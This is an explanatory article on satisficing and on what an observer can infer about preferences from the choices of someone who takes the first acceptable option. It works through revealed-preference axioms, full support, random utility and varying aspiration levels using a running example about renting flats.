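# Satisficing and unknown aspiration levels: what choices reveal about preferences when people take the first acceptable option

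## What satisficing is and what it means to recover preferences

Satisficing means examining options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. The lowest value a person will accept is their aspiration level. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have studied satisficing since the 1950s, usually as an alternative to the assumption that people pick the best option available. Satisficing makes it harder to infer people's preferences from their choices, because a satisficer's choice depends partly on the order in which they examine the options.

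Suppose a woman arranges to view four flats, a, b, c and d, in that order. They are worth 6, 3, 9 and 5 to her, and she will accept any flat worth at least 5. She views a, signs the lease and cancels the other viewings, so she never sees c, which she would have preferred. An observer who knows that all four flats were on the market and that she took a would ordinarily conclude, wrongly, that she prefers a to c. If she had seen c first, she would have taken it, and the observer would have drawn the opposite conclusion, even though her tastes were the same.

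### Simon's proposal

The model goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economic theory made unrealistic assumptions about how people choose. To choose as the theory requires, a person has to put a value on every possible outcome of every option, rank them all consistently, and often attach probabilities to them. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that anyone does this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complex. He allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind, but without evidence for that, he thought it reasonable to look for a different decision process.

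Simon roughly estimated how much work a lower standard saves. In the middle of a chess game, looking sixteen moves ahead (eight by each player) gives about 10^24 legal continuations. When Simon looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one in two such positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. He also doubted that people always have a single scale for weighing a job's salary against its climate and prestige, which they don't need if they only ask whether each is acceptable.

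Simon sorted outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary. He assumed that a person who examines options in sequence chooses the first satisfactory one. He expected the aspiration level to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He also wrote that when a chess player has several moves that force mate, it is very hard for an observer to predict which one the player will make, because no theory predicts the order in which the player will look at them.

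The word "satisficing" first appeared in a 1956 follow-up to Simon's 1955 paper, according to the survey *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) explains it as a merger of "satisfying" and "sufficing". Economists were slow to take up Simon's ideas, and the survey found only 35 citations of the 1955 paper up to 1969. Google Scholar listed nearly 24,000 by September 2023, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024). Satisficing now has experimental support as well. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin found that most of their laboratory subjects searched in sequence and stopped once they reached a satisfactory level.

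### The model in four parts

Stated exactly, a satisficer has:

- Values. Each option x is worth u(x) to the chooser. In the example u(a) = 6, u(b) = 3, u(c) = 9 and u(d) = 5, so her underlying preference, meaning her own ranking of the flats, is c, a, d, b.
- An aspiration level t. An option is satisfactory if u(x) ≥ t. With t = 5, flats a, c and d are satisfactory and b is not.
- A search order, which is the sequence in which she examines the options on the menu. (A menu is whatever set of options is available on one occasion.) Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, built a theory of choice around such sequences.
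- A fallback rule for the case in which nothing on the menu is satisfactory.

She goes through the menu in order and takes the first x with u(x) ≥ t. If none qualifies, the fallback rule decides, and authors differ on what that rule should be. In *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, Dean (2017) describes a car buyer who goes back over the lot when no car meets the requirements. If the buyer then takes the best car seen, the rule is perfect recall. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) have the chooser take the last option on the list, as someone who cannot return to earlier options must. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, Kovach and Ülkü (2020) have the chooser take nothing. If t were 10, the woman would get c under perfect recall, d under Rubinstein and Salant's rule, and no flat under Kovach and Ülkü's.

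Maximising is the limiting case of satisficing in which only the best is good enough. If her aspiration level is 9 and she has perfect recall, she takes c whenever it is on the menu, wherever it comes in the order. Without c, she views every flat, finds none satisfactory, and goes back to the best of them. Either way, she ends up with the best flat on the menu. Any level above 6 would have the same effect here, because it leaves at most one satisfactory flat. Without perfect recall, if she had to take the last flat whenever none was satisfactory, she could end up with b despite her high standards. At the other extreme, a level of 3 or less makes every flat acceptable, so her choices reflect only the agent's schedule.

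The size of the numbers doesn't affect her choices. If the 9 were 900, she would behave in exactly the same way. An observer of her choices could therefore recover at most the ranking and the point where the aspiration level divides it.

### Revealed preference and its axioms

The standard method for inferring preferences from choices is revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a consumer who chose x when y was also available has revealed a preference for x over y. This inference depends on the assumption that people choose what they like best, so the theory includes tests of whether their choices are consistent.

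Samuelson's own test is the weak axiom, which says that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. A satisficer can easily fail this test. Suppose the woman chooses from a, c and d, views a first, and takes it. On another occasion she chooses from only a and c, views c first, and takes it. She has now revealed a preference for a over c and for c over a.

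Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, extends the ban on reversals to cycles of any length. Suppose the woman chooses from three menus of two flats each, taking a over c, c over d, and d over a, because all three flats are satisfactory and she saw the chosen one first each time. No pair of flats occurs twice, so there is no direct reversal and the weak axiom holds. But the revealed preferences form a cycle, which no ranking can produce. An observer who also saw her choose from a, c and d together would detect the problem with the weak axiom alone, since whichever flat she took would contradict one of the earlier choices. In practice observers see only some menus. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the condition that a finite record of purchases must meet for some utility function to explain it, which is a slightly relaxed version of the strong axiom.

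Choices can pass these tests without revealing the person's preferences. If the agent always schedules viewings alphabetically, the woman takes a whenever it is on the menu, otherwise c, otherwise d, and b only when there is nothing else. Her choices satisfy both axioms, but they fit a person who maximises according to the ranking a, c, d, b, which is not her ranking. Rubinstein and Salant make the general point with a more extreme case, a person who always picks what makes him least happy. His choices are also consistent, but a preference inferred from them would be the reverse of his real one.

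### What it means to identify a preference

A preference is identified when the data, together with the observer's assumptions, leave only one possibility. It is partially identified when they narrow the possibilities but leave more than one. A simple count with the flats shows how much the assumptions contribute, which is easy to underrate.

There are 24 ways to rank four flats without ties. An observer who sees the woman take flat a and assumes that she maximises would narrow these to the six rankings with a at the top, but her real ranking is not among them. An observer who assumes that she satisfices, and who knows that she viewed a first, cannot rule out any of the 24, because even the worst of the four might have been good enough for her.

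Suppose she now views the flats in the order b, a, c, d and again takes a. Either b fell short of her aspiration level and a met it, or no flat was satisfactory and she came back to a as the best of the four. In both cases she prefers a to b, so her true ranking is one of the 12 that place a above b. Her preference is therefore partially identified, but we still don't know whether she likes a better than c.

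All this assumes that the observer knows the search order. If the order is unknown, any record of choices fits a satisficer with very low standards who always happened to see the chosen option first. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, therefore say that standard choice data do not easily test the model, and they add assumptions about how the order varies. Rubinstein and Salant prefer that observers use the order where they can see it, as they often can with a sales brochure or a page of search results.

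An observer can recover much more in some models than in others. Giarlotta and Petralia describe a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which people notice each option with some probability and choose the best of those they notice. In that model, an observer can uniquely identify both the ranking and the probabilities from choice data. Kovach and Ülkü report that in their own model of satisficing, where the aspiration level is random, choices in general reveal the model's components only partly.

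### Indifference, error and ignorance

The woman prefers c to a, although some of the literature would treat her as indifferent between them. Artinger and colleagues, for example, describe a family of models in which a satisficer perceives unequal options as equivalent. Choices from lists can't show whether she is indifferent. Rubinstein and Salant show that, with the last-option fallback, a satisficer chooses exactly like a person with two classes of equally good options, who takes the first of the satisfactory ones or, if there are none, the last of the others. Simon addressed the objection that a man selling his house may find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory and still prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers may come one by one, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before hearing the next. When several good offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes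 the highest. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, likewise allow a satisficer who later comes across something better to switch to it, which an indifferent person would have no reason to do.

Satisficing also differs from random error. Someone who misjudges flats now and then will sometimes take b even with a, c and d on offer, but the woman never does. If her preferences stay fixed and only the search order varies at random, then in the model of Aguiar and colleagues her choices vary only among the satisfactory options and otherwise look like ordinary maximising. A person with her preferences who made mistakes but leaned towards better options would take c more often than d, because c is worth almost twice as much to her. If every order of viewing is equally likely, however, she takes a, c and d a third of the time each. Counting how often she picks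 each flat would therefore suggest that she values the three equally.

Ignorance that an option exists is harder to tell apart from satisficing, because in both cases the person never looks at c. Simon's paper already distinguishes the options available from those the person "considers", and a separate literature on limited consideration has grown out of that remark. The two explanations predict different choices when a is no longer available. The satisficer carries on down her list, rejects b and takes c, while a maximiser who has never heard of c compares b with d and takes d. In one well-known version of limited consideration, the person maximises over the options she notices. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, choices that never violate the weak axiom carry no information about preference in this version.

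### Different uses of the word

Artinger and colleagues find two largely separate research traditions. In the first, which is close to mainstream economics, researchers study choice under risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Satisficing usually looks inferior to optimising in this work, and many of the models include no search, only a utility function with a jump or a kink at the aspiration level. In the second, which is stronger in psychology and management, researchers study situations where nobody can list every possible outcome beforehand. They treat satisficing as a working rule and often find that it does well. Their examples include used-car dealers who start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Some writers call any decision that does not optimise "satisficing", a usage that Artinger and colleagues could not find in Simon's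 early work.

Psychologists also use "satisficer" to describe a type of person. Schwartz and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,747 students and other adults and derived a 13-item Maximization Scale, with items on shopping, renting videos and holding oneself to high standards. High scorers are called maximisers and low scorers satisficers. The maximisers tended to be less happy and more prone to regret. Researchers have since disputed what the scale measures, and the review *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* calls for a clearer definition of "maximization". In any case, a low score describes someone's general habits, so an observer cannot infer from it which flats that person would accept or in what order the flats came up.

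## What choices reveal when the aspiration level is fixed

### A search order that never changes

When the agent always schedules viewings alphabetically, the woman's choices fit the false ranking a, c, d, b. Any satisficer who keeps the same aspiration level and always searches in the same order looks like a maximiser. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove this using an employer who interviews job candidates alphabetically and hires the first who is good enough. They construct the false ranking by putting the satisfactory options at the top, in the order the chooser examines them, and the unsatisfactory ones below. Whenever a menu contains a satisfactory option, the highest-ranked option is the first satisfactory one the chooser reaches, so she takes it.

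The lower part of the ranking depends on the fallback rule. With perfect recall, the unsatisfactory options keep their true order, because the chooser compares them all and takes the best. Osborne and Rubinstein's employer instead hires the last candidate if nobody is good enough, so the unsatisfactory candidates are ranked in reverse order of search. In their numerical example, options worth −1, −2, 1 and 3 come up in that order and the aspiration level is 0. An observer would wrongly rank 1 above 3 and −2 above −1. Only one of the woman's flats is unsatisfactory, so both rules give the ranking a, c, d, b.

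No test of consistency can expose the mistake. If someone makes one choice from each menu, the property to test is property α, which requires that a person who takes x from a menu also take x from any smaller menu that still contains it. Osborne and Rubinstein show that, with finitely many options, choices have this property exactly when some ranking explains them. The woman's choices always have it, because if the agent withdraws flats she would not have taken, the flat she takes is still the first satisfactory one on her list.

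Few patterns of choice pass the test. With three options, Osborne and Rubinstein count 24 possible patterns, and only six fit a ranking. With four flats, only 24 of 20,736 patterns fit. Someone who chose haphazardly among the four flats would almost certainly fail, but the woman passes every time.

Most subjects' choices also fitted maximisation perfectly in two experiments that Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) reanalysed in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. Subjects chose from menus of up to four or five options, and the smaller experiment used all 11 menus of two or more that can be made from four options. With so few options, most of these subjects probably compared them all. But subjects who read down the list in the same order each time and stopped early would also have made choices that fitted maximisation perfectly.

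With perfect recall, the false ranking is partly right. It correctly puts b last, and only the order of a, c and d comes from the agent's schedule. But the observer can't know this, because the choices don't show where the aspiration level lies. She would have made the same choices if she found all four options acceptable and the agent's schedule was a, c, d, b, in which case all 24 rankings would remain possible. An observer who knew that the schedule was alphabetical could work out that she had passed over b to reach c and d, which would leave six rankings, all with b last.

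### Why any record fits when the order can vary

Agents don't always list flats alphabetically. Suppose this one does when there are two flats but reverses the order when there are more. The woman now takes d from a menu of a, c and d, but takes a from a menu of a and d. This violates property α, so the observer can tell that she isn't maximising a fixed ranking. It is much less clear what else the observer can learn.

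Aguiar and colleagues study how often a person takes each option from each menu. An observer might estimate these frequencies from one person's repeated choices or from many people's pooled choices. Aguiar and colleagues hold tastes and the aspiration level fixed and let only the search order vary at random. It doesn't matter to them why the order varies. A traveller in an airport bookshop might search alphabetically on some days and by genre on others, or the shop might sometimes put thrillers at the front and sometimes romantic comedies.

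Write p(x, A) for the probability that the chooser takes option x from menu A. Their fallback rule is perfect recall, so:

- If x is satisfactory, p(x, A) is the probability that she reaches x before any other satisfactory option on A.
- If nothing on A is satisfactory, p(x, A) is 1 for the best option and 0 for the others.
- If x is unsatisfactory but something else on A is satisfactory, p(x, A) is 0.

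They illustrate this with a menu of three options, here called x, y and z, of which only x and y are satisfactory.

| Search order | Probability | Option taken |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1/12 | x |
| x, z, y | 1/6 | x |
| y, x, z | 1/3 | y |
| y, z, x | 1/24 | y |
| z, x, y | 1/8 | x |
| z, y, x | 1/4 | y |

Summing the rows gives a probability of 3/8 that the chooser takes x and 5/8 that she takes y. She never takes z, even though she looks at it first 3/8 of the time.

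The calculation used nothing about the values of x and y except that both are satisfactory, so the result doesn't show that the chooser prefers y to x. Boccardi Chalela (2016) returns to this example in *What Can Be Learned from Observed Behavior?* and makes x worth 3 and y worth 2, so the chooser takes the better option less often. Boccardi Chalela then moves 1/12 of the probability from the order y, x, z to the order x, y, z. The chooser's tastes stay the same, but the chance of x rises to 11/24 and the average value of what the chooser gets rises from 19/8 to 59/24.

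In this example the search probabilities were given. If an observer has to infer them, satisficing can fit any choice frequencies, as Aguiar and colleagues prove. In the proof, the aspiration level is below the value of the worst option, so the chooser always takes the first option she examines. Let p(x, A) be the frequency with which option x is chosen from menu A. For each menu A and each option x on it, the search orders that begin with x are assigned a total probability of p(x, A), split equally among them. The chooser then takes x from A with probability p(x, A).

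Suppose the woman takes b from the full menu 70% of the time and each of the other flats 10% of the time, but never takes b when the choice is between b and c. The observer can explain this by assuming that every flat is good enough for her. Six of the 24 viewing orders begin with b, so each of them gets a probability of 0.7/6, or about 12%. When only b and c are available, she always sees c first. This explanation works equally well for all 24 rankings of the flats. More data would not help, because the proof already takes the exact frequencies as known.

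Related models have a similar problem. Akgün and Gerasimou consider someone who takes x over y, y over z, and z over x, and who takes x when all three are available. They find 12 ways to explain these four choices if the person first eliminates options by one criterion and then chooses by another, and 11 if the person maximises but overlooks some options in a particular way. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, let both tastes and attention vary. They show that any choice frequencies fit the model if the observer assumes only that the distribution of tastes is the same on every menu, or only that people become no more likely to consider a given set of options as the menu grows. The observer can reject the model only by assuming both.

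### Full support

For satisficing, Aguiar and colleagues solve the problem by assuming what they call full support. Each option on every menu must have some chance, however small, of being examined first. This chance can differ across options and menus.

The woman will now sometimes take a satisfactory flat from any menu that includes it, because she will sometimes see it first, but she will never take an unsatisfactory flat when a satisfactory one is available. An observer who has seen her choose from every possible menu can therefore identify the satisfactory flats as those she has some chance of taking from every menu that includes them. We can call these the always-chosen options.

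Aguiar and colleagues then state two axioms:

- **Predictable choice below the aspiration level.** If an option is not always-chosen, then from any given menu the person either takes it every time or never takes it.
- **The strong axiom, applied to frequencies.** If a person sometimes takes x from a menu that contains y, she reveals that x is at least as good as y. If she never takes y from that menu, she reveals that x is strictly better. When a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y, no menu may reveal that y is strictly better than x.

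They prove that a satisficer with full support could have produced a set of frequencies if and only if the frequencies satisfy both axioms. The model therefore now rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose someone always takes x when it is available, but splits evenly between y and z when it is not. The split would mean y and z are both satisfactory, so she should sometimes find y before x and take it. She never does, which violates the first axiom.

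The strong axiom excludes a person who always takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. The woman once made a similar cycle of single choices, taking a over c, c over d, and d over a. With full support, she would sometimes take each flat in each pair, so her choice frequencies would reveal no strict preference among the three and therefore no cycle.

These axioms depend only on whether someone takes an option always, sometimes or never, so they are fragile when mistakes can turn "never" into "sometimes". Aguiar and colleagues note that if a person takes every option on every menu at least occasionally, the frequencies automatically satisfy both axioms. If the woman signs for the wrong flat once in a thousand times, and any flat could be the wrong one, an observer who applies the model literally has to conclude that all four flats satisfy her and learns nothing about how she ranks them.

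Manzini and Mariotti's model, in which people choose the best of the options they happen to notice, also gives every option some chance of being chosen from every menu. Data from that model therefore always fit satisficing with full support. From the same data, an observer who assumes Manzini and Mariotti's model can infer a complete ranking, while one who assumes satisficing can infer no ranking.

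### What the observer can and cannot recover

Aguiar and colleagues show that, given full support and choice frequencies from every menu, an observer can identify the set of satisfactory options, the ranking of the unsatisfactory ones, and the probability that the chooser finds each satisfactory option on a menu before the others. The observer learns the ranking from menus with no satisfactory options, where the chooser looks at everything and takes the best.

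This last step relies on perfect recall. If she had to take the last flat she viewed whenever none was satisfactory, her choices among unsatisfactory flats would vary with the search order too. The observer would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent between them.

The observer can never recover the ranking of the satisfactory options. If flat c were worth 5.5 instead of 9, the woman would take it exactly as often as before. How much the observer learns therefore depends on how demanding she is. For the flats, with full support and every menu observed, the possibilities are:

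| Aspiration level | Satisfactory flats | What the observer learns | Rankings left, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | a, b, c, d | no ranking | 24 |
| Above 3, up to 5 | a, c, d | b is last | 6 |
| Above 5, up to 6 | a, c | d is third, b is last | 2 |
| Above 6 | c or none | the whole ranking | 1 |

People who are easy to please reveal the least about what they like. If k options are satisfactory, the observer can't rule out any ranking of those k. With ten satisfactory options, there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Boccardi Chalela finds that random variation in the aspiration level doesn't help the observer if it is independent of the search order, because a fixed level with a different distribution of search orders can produce the same choice frequencies.

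The woman's own aspiration level is 5. If all viewing orders are equally likely, she takes a, c and d equally often, so her flat is worth about 6.7 on average, although one worth 9 is on the market. If only two of the three are available, she takes each half the time.

The shares are equal because she is equally likely to see each of the three flats first. Suppose instead that flat d is next door to the agent's office, so that she sees it before a and c half the time, and sees each of those first a quarter of the time. She then takes d half the time, even though she likes it least. If c were next door instead, her most frequent choice would also be her favourite, but only by coincidence. The frequencies measure how easy each satisfactory flat is to find, not how much she likes it.

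### Random search and random tastes

Economists usually explain varying choices with a random utility model, in which the chooser always maximises but uses a ranking drawn at random each time. Kashaev and Aguiar trace the model to Block and Marschak in 1960 and Falmagne in 1978. Researchers often apply it to a population, with the draws representing people with different tastes. They can generally recover the distribution of rankings only in part, but they can identify the share of people who rank each option first.

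Satisficing fits this model if the search order has the same distribution on every menu. This would be true if the woman drew an order for all four flats and skipped any that were unavailable. Aguiar and colleagues think this is reasonable where some options are more noticeable, as a book with a bright pink cover is likely to catch the eye before a dark brown one whatever else is on the shelf. Each search order then gives a false ranking of the kind Osborne and Rubinstein construct, with the satisfactory options in the order of search and the unsatisfactory ones below them. Drawing a search order at random therefore leads to the same choices as drawing one of these rankings and picking the highest-ranked flat available.

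The possible rankings of the flats all put b last, with a, c and d in any of six orders, and each ranking has a probability of 1/6. Now suppose 300 people share her aspiration level and her tastes, so all of them like c best, and they see the flats in random order. About 100 of them take each of a, c and d. An analyst using a random utility model would wrongly conclude that a third of them like a best, a third c and a third d. The shares are actually the proportions of people who saw each satisfactory flat before the other two.

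The analyst would still correctly predict that if the landlord withdrew flat d, the 300 people would divide equally between a and c. But the analyst would also think that 100 people had lost their favourite flat. Apart from the trouble of another viewing or two, those people would be better off, because they prefer both a and c to d.

Random utility models have an exact test, called total monotonicity. For an option x on a menu A, it requires

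f(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|D∖A| p(x, D) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every menu D that contains all of A, and |D∖A| is the number of options on D that are not on A. So one starts with p(x, A), subtracts the probabilities for menus with one extra option, adds those for menus with two extra, and so on. The requirement implies that enlarging a menu can never make x more likely. It also implies that adding a particular option takes no more from x on a large menu than on a small one.

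Aguiar and colleagues give an example with four options in which someone chooses a from {a, b} with probability 0.2. The probability falls to 0.19 if either c or d joins the menu, and to 0.17 if both do. It never rises as the menu grows, but adding c lowers it by 0.01 when d is absent and by 0.02 when d is present, so f = 0.2 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17 = −0.01, and the pattern fails. With a single distribution of search orders, this can't happen to a satisfactory option. Adding c causes c to be chosen instead of a only when c comes before a and a comes before every other satisfactory option, and adding d can only make that rarer.

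They prove that full-support satisficing with a single search distribution is exactly the overlap between full-support satisficing and random utility, so the frequencies must satisfy both of their axioms and total monotonicity. Random utility allows a population in which half rank three options x, y, z and the other half rank them x, z, y. Everyone then takes x when it is available, and they split between y and z when it isn't, which is the pattern that violated the first axiom. If the agent tends to show a first only when b is also on the list, adding b makes the woman more likely to take a, which satisficing allows but no random utility model does.

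The observer needs full support even when the search distribution is the same for every menu. Aguiar and colleagues show that, without it, satisficing allows exactly the same choice frequencies as random utility, because one can declare every option satisfactory and treat the rankings in any random utility model as search orders. For the flats, an observer could say that b is good enough for the woman, perhaps even her favourite, but that the agent always shows it last. Full support rules out this explanation. Without full support, the observer is left with 24 possible rankings instead of six.

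### Ties and missing menus

The woman's frequencies also fit someone who inspects every flat, is indifferent between a, c and d, and picks one of them at random. Aguiar and colleagues show that, in general, a satisficer with full support is indistinguishable from a maximiser who is indifferent only among the best options and sometimes picks each of them. If they also allow ties among the unsatisfactory options, they can drop their first axiom and keep only the strong axiom.

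It still matters which description is right, because an indifferent person loses nothing by taking d instead of c, while the woman gets a flat worth 5 instead of one worth 9. Suppose the landlord of c lowers the rent slightly. The indifferent person would now take c every time, because it has become the best, but the woman would still take it a third of the time. An observer who can safely assume that people prefer lower rents could use this difference to tell the two apart, though it would not show whether the woman likes c better than a.

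The recovery results so far assume that the observer sees choices from every menu. With 20 flats, there are over a million menus of two or more. Aguiar and colleagues note that menus of two and three are enough, which reduces the number to 1,330, but the observer still needs enough choices from each menu to estimate the frequencies.

When the observer hasn't seen choices from every menu, the axioms are still the right test of the model, but it may be impossible to tell whether some options are satisfactory. An option is certainly satisfactory if the person takes it sometimes but not always from some menu, and certainly unsatisfactory if there is a menu from which she never takes it. Any other option could be either. Suppose the observer has seen the woman choose only between a and c, where she splits evenly, and between b and d, where she always takes d. Flats a and c are satisfactory and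 b isn't, but d might be satisfactory or just the better of two unsatisfactory flats.

The observer can learn which options are satisfactory from a single large menu. Suppose the observer sees her choose repeatedly from all four flats. If she picks a, c and d equally often and never picks b, then a, c and d are satisfactory and b is not. The observer needs the smaller menus only to rank the unsatisfactory options and to test the axioms. This helps in practice because a shop's records usually cover one large, slowly changing menu. But the observer then relies heavily on full support for that menu.

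### How plausible full support is

If full support fails, the observer mistakes some acceptable options for unsatisfactory ones. People never choose these options because they always find another acceptable one first and stop looking.

Full support is most plausible in a bookshop, where customers come in by different doors, start in different aisles, and find different books on the front table each month. Even there, search follows patterns. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found in experiments that people changed their search order systematically when the decision environment changed. Full support can still hold if every option has some chance of being seen first, but a book on the bottom shelf at the back may have almost none.

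A very small chance satisfies the assumption but is of little use. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 sees a particular acceptable flat first, and visitors take it only if they see it first. An observer with 1,000 recorded choices has about a 90% chance of never seeing anyone take the flat, and would then wrongly classify it as unsatisfactory.

Ranked lists are worse because, if everyone reads the same search results from the top, the order is fixed and the observer infers the false ranking again. Sorting options help only slightly. On a property site with 200 flats and three ways to sort them, at most three flats can appear first, whereas full support requires each of the 200 to have a chance of being first. Ordering results by popularity creates a further problem, because people take what they see first and their choices then keep it near the top. Personalised results do vary in order, but the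 order depends on the site's estimate of each person's tastes, so an observer who pools people's choices can no longer treat it as unrelated to what they like.

Nevertheless, researchers usually defend the assumption by pooling many people's choices. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021), which concerns a different model of attention, suggests interpreting full support as rich variation in what people notice within a population that shares the same preferences. But the larger and more varied the population, the less likely its members are to all share the same tastes, let alone the same aspiration level. Using one person's repeated choices avoids this problem, but that person may well search in much the same way every time.

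An observer who can record what people looked at, as Dean (2017) recommends, needs to assume less about the order. Otherwise, the safest course is to shuffle the list to create full support. Shuffling can leave the satisficers who use the list worse off. If a site already lists flat c first, the woman gets a flat worth 9, but with a shuffled list she gets one worth about 6.7 on average.

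## When the aspiration level changes from one occasion to the next

The woman's aspiration level is usually 5, but she may hold out for a flat worth 7 on Monday, when she has the whole week for viewings, and settle for one worth 5 on Friday because she wants to sign before the weekend. Her choices then contradict each other, although her tastes haven't changed. An observer who knows the search order can still learn more from these choices than if her level were always 5, because she views and compares more flats when she holds out for a better one.

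### Mondays and Fridays

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) gives the example of someone who often chooses among three options, a, b and c, and always goes through them in alphabetical order. On Mondays this person takes c whenever it is available and otherwise a, while on Fridays they take a whenever it is available and otherwise c. Taken separately, Monday's choices fit a maximiser who ranks the options c, a, b, and Friday's fit one who ranks them a, c, b. The two rankings put a and c in opposite orders, which raises the question of which one the person prefers.

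Rubinstein and Salant think an observer can answer only by assuming something about why behaviour changes when preferences don't. Suppose the person is a satisficer with perfect recall whose aspiration level varies from day to day. Friday's choice of a over c then reveals little, since a comes first and may have been good enough. On Monday, though, the person looked at a, carried on and chose c, so either a was unsatisfactory and c satisfactory, or neither was satisfactory and c was the better of the two. Either way, the person must prefer c to a, and the only ranking that fits both days is c, a, b.

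In the flats example, on a day when the woman's level is 7, only c satisfies her, so with perfect recall she chooses like a maximiser, and her choices fit her true ranking c, a, d, b. On a day when her level is 5, they fit the false ranking a, c, d, b. An observer who assumes that she maximises has two conflicting rankings and no reason to trust either. The model-free approach to welfare, which Rubinstein and Salant reject, would accept only what holds on both days, so it would leave a and c unranked.

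### Which part of a ranking to trust

Rubinstein and Salant turn this reasoning into a general rule. The displayed ranking is the ranking that fits one day's choices. Its upper tail is the longest stretch from the top that runs in search order, and its lower tail is everything below that. Under this rule, if x is above y in a displayed ranking and y is in the lower tail, the person prefers x to y.

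It works because a satisficer's displayed ranking always has the satisfactory options at the top, in search order. If y had been satisfactory that day, everything above it would have been satisfactory too, and the ranking down to y would follow search order. An option in the lower tail was therefore unsatisfactory. Any option above it was either satisfactory, and so better, or unsatisfactory but preferred when she compared the two.

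At level 5 the woman's displayed ranking is a, c, d, b. She views the first three in that order, but she views b before c, so the lower tail is b alone. The observer learns only that b is the worst, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings. At level 7 the displayed ranking is c, a, d, b. She views a before c, so the upper tail is c alone, and a, d and b make up the lower tail. The rule now gives every comparison, so one day at level 7 is enough to show that c is best, followed by a, d and b.

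Two options in the upper tail remain unranked, and they may not have been satisfactory. At level 5.5, flat d is no longer satisfactory, but the displayed ranking is still a, c, d, b, because d is the better of the two unsatisfactory flats and the last one she views.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that no observer can infer more than this, because the person's underlying preference could be any ranking that agrees with the comparisons from the rule, and no other. Choices can also refute the model. If the woman's choices on Wednesday fit the ranking d, a, c, b, the upper tail would be d alone, and she would have to prefer d to a, but Monday's choices imply the opposite. No satisficer with perfect recall, fixed tastes and an alphabetical schedule could have made both sets of choices, whatever her aspiration levels were.

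Their proof also shows that, if the choices fit the model, the displayed ranking with the largest lower tail already includes every comparison that the other days provide. The observer learns the woman's preferences from her most demanding day and can use the other days only to test the model. It therefore helps the observer that her level sometimes rises above 6. If it moved between 2 and 5, her choices would still be inconsistent, since she would take b ahead of c and d on her least demanding days, but the observer would learn only that b is the worst.

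The observer can identify a unique preference ranking exactly when the top two options of some displayed ranking are out of search order. Two satisfactory options can't be out of order, so on that day at most one option was satisfactory, and the person compared all the rest. The best option must therefore come later in the search than the second best. If the agent showed the flats in the order c, d, a, b, the observer could never learn whether the woman prefers c to a, however high her level went, because she would always reach c first. If the agent showed them in her order of preference, the displayed ranking would be c, a, d, b at every level. She would always get the best flat available, but an observer who allowed for satisficing couldn't rule out any of the 24 rankings.

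### When she can't go back

On a day when the aspiration level is high, much of what the observer learns comes from perfect recall. Rubinstein and Salant also work out the case in which the person takes the last option if nothing is satisfactory. The unsatisfactory options then appear in reverse search order at the bottom of the displayed ranking, as they do for Osborne and Rubinstein's employer.

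In the displayed ranking, the last option in the search order (d for the flats) now separates the satisfactory options above it from the unsatisfactory ones below it. The observer can infer only that everything above d is better than everything below it. The observer can never tell where d itself belongs in the woman's preferences, because when she reaches d she takes it whether or not it is good enough.

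The table compares the two fallback rules for the flats, viewed in the order a, b, c, d.

| Level that day | Displayed ranking, perfect recall | Rankings left | Displayed ranking, last option | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | a, b, c, d | 24 | a, b, c, d | 24 |
| Above 3, up to 6 | a, c, d, b | 6 | a, c, d, b | 8 |
| Above 6, up to 9 | c, a, d, b | 1 | c, d, b, a | 8 |
| Above 9 | c, a, d, b | 1 | d, c, b, a | 24 |

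Very high standards are as uninformative as very low ones when she can't go back, because she ends up with whatever comes last. Here the fluctuation itself does help. A day at level 5 shows that a and c are both better than b, and a day at level 7 shows that c is better than both a and b. Together they rank c above a and a above b, with d anywhere, which leaves four possible rankings, whereas either day alone leaves eight. Each day only divides the flats into two groups, so the observer needs levels that divide them in different places to build up a ranking.

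An observer can sometimes tell which fallback rule a person uses. Rubinstein and Salant note that the Monday choices in their example don't fit the last-option rule. Someone who takes c from all three options must have found a and b unsatisfactory, so under that rule they would take b when only a and b are available, but this person takes a. When the choices fit both rules, every ranking possible under perfect recall is also possible under the last-option rule, so a cautious observer can assume the last-option rule and still draw correct conclusions if the person actually has perfect recall.

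### What the observer has to assume

The conclusion that the person prefers c to a depends on assuming that they satisfice. Rubinstein and Salant analyse another explanation for inconsistent rankings, in which people make small errors that can only swap options next to each other in their true ranking. Monday's c, a, b and Friday's a, c, b fit that explanation too. The observer would then learn that b is the worst but nothing about how a and c compare, since either day's ranking could contain the error. Rubinstein and Salant advise keeping every explanation that the data haven't refuted, so here the observer can't tell whether the person prefers c to a without other grounds for believing in satisficing.

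The observer must also know the search order, because the same reversal could occur at a constant aspiration level if the order changed between Monday and Friday. Boccardi Chalela's finding that a random level doesn't help the observer comes from a model in which the search order is also random and the observer doesn't see that order.

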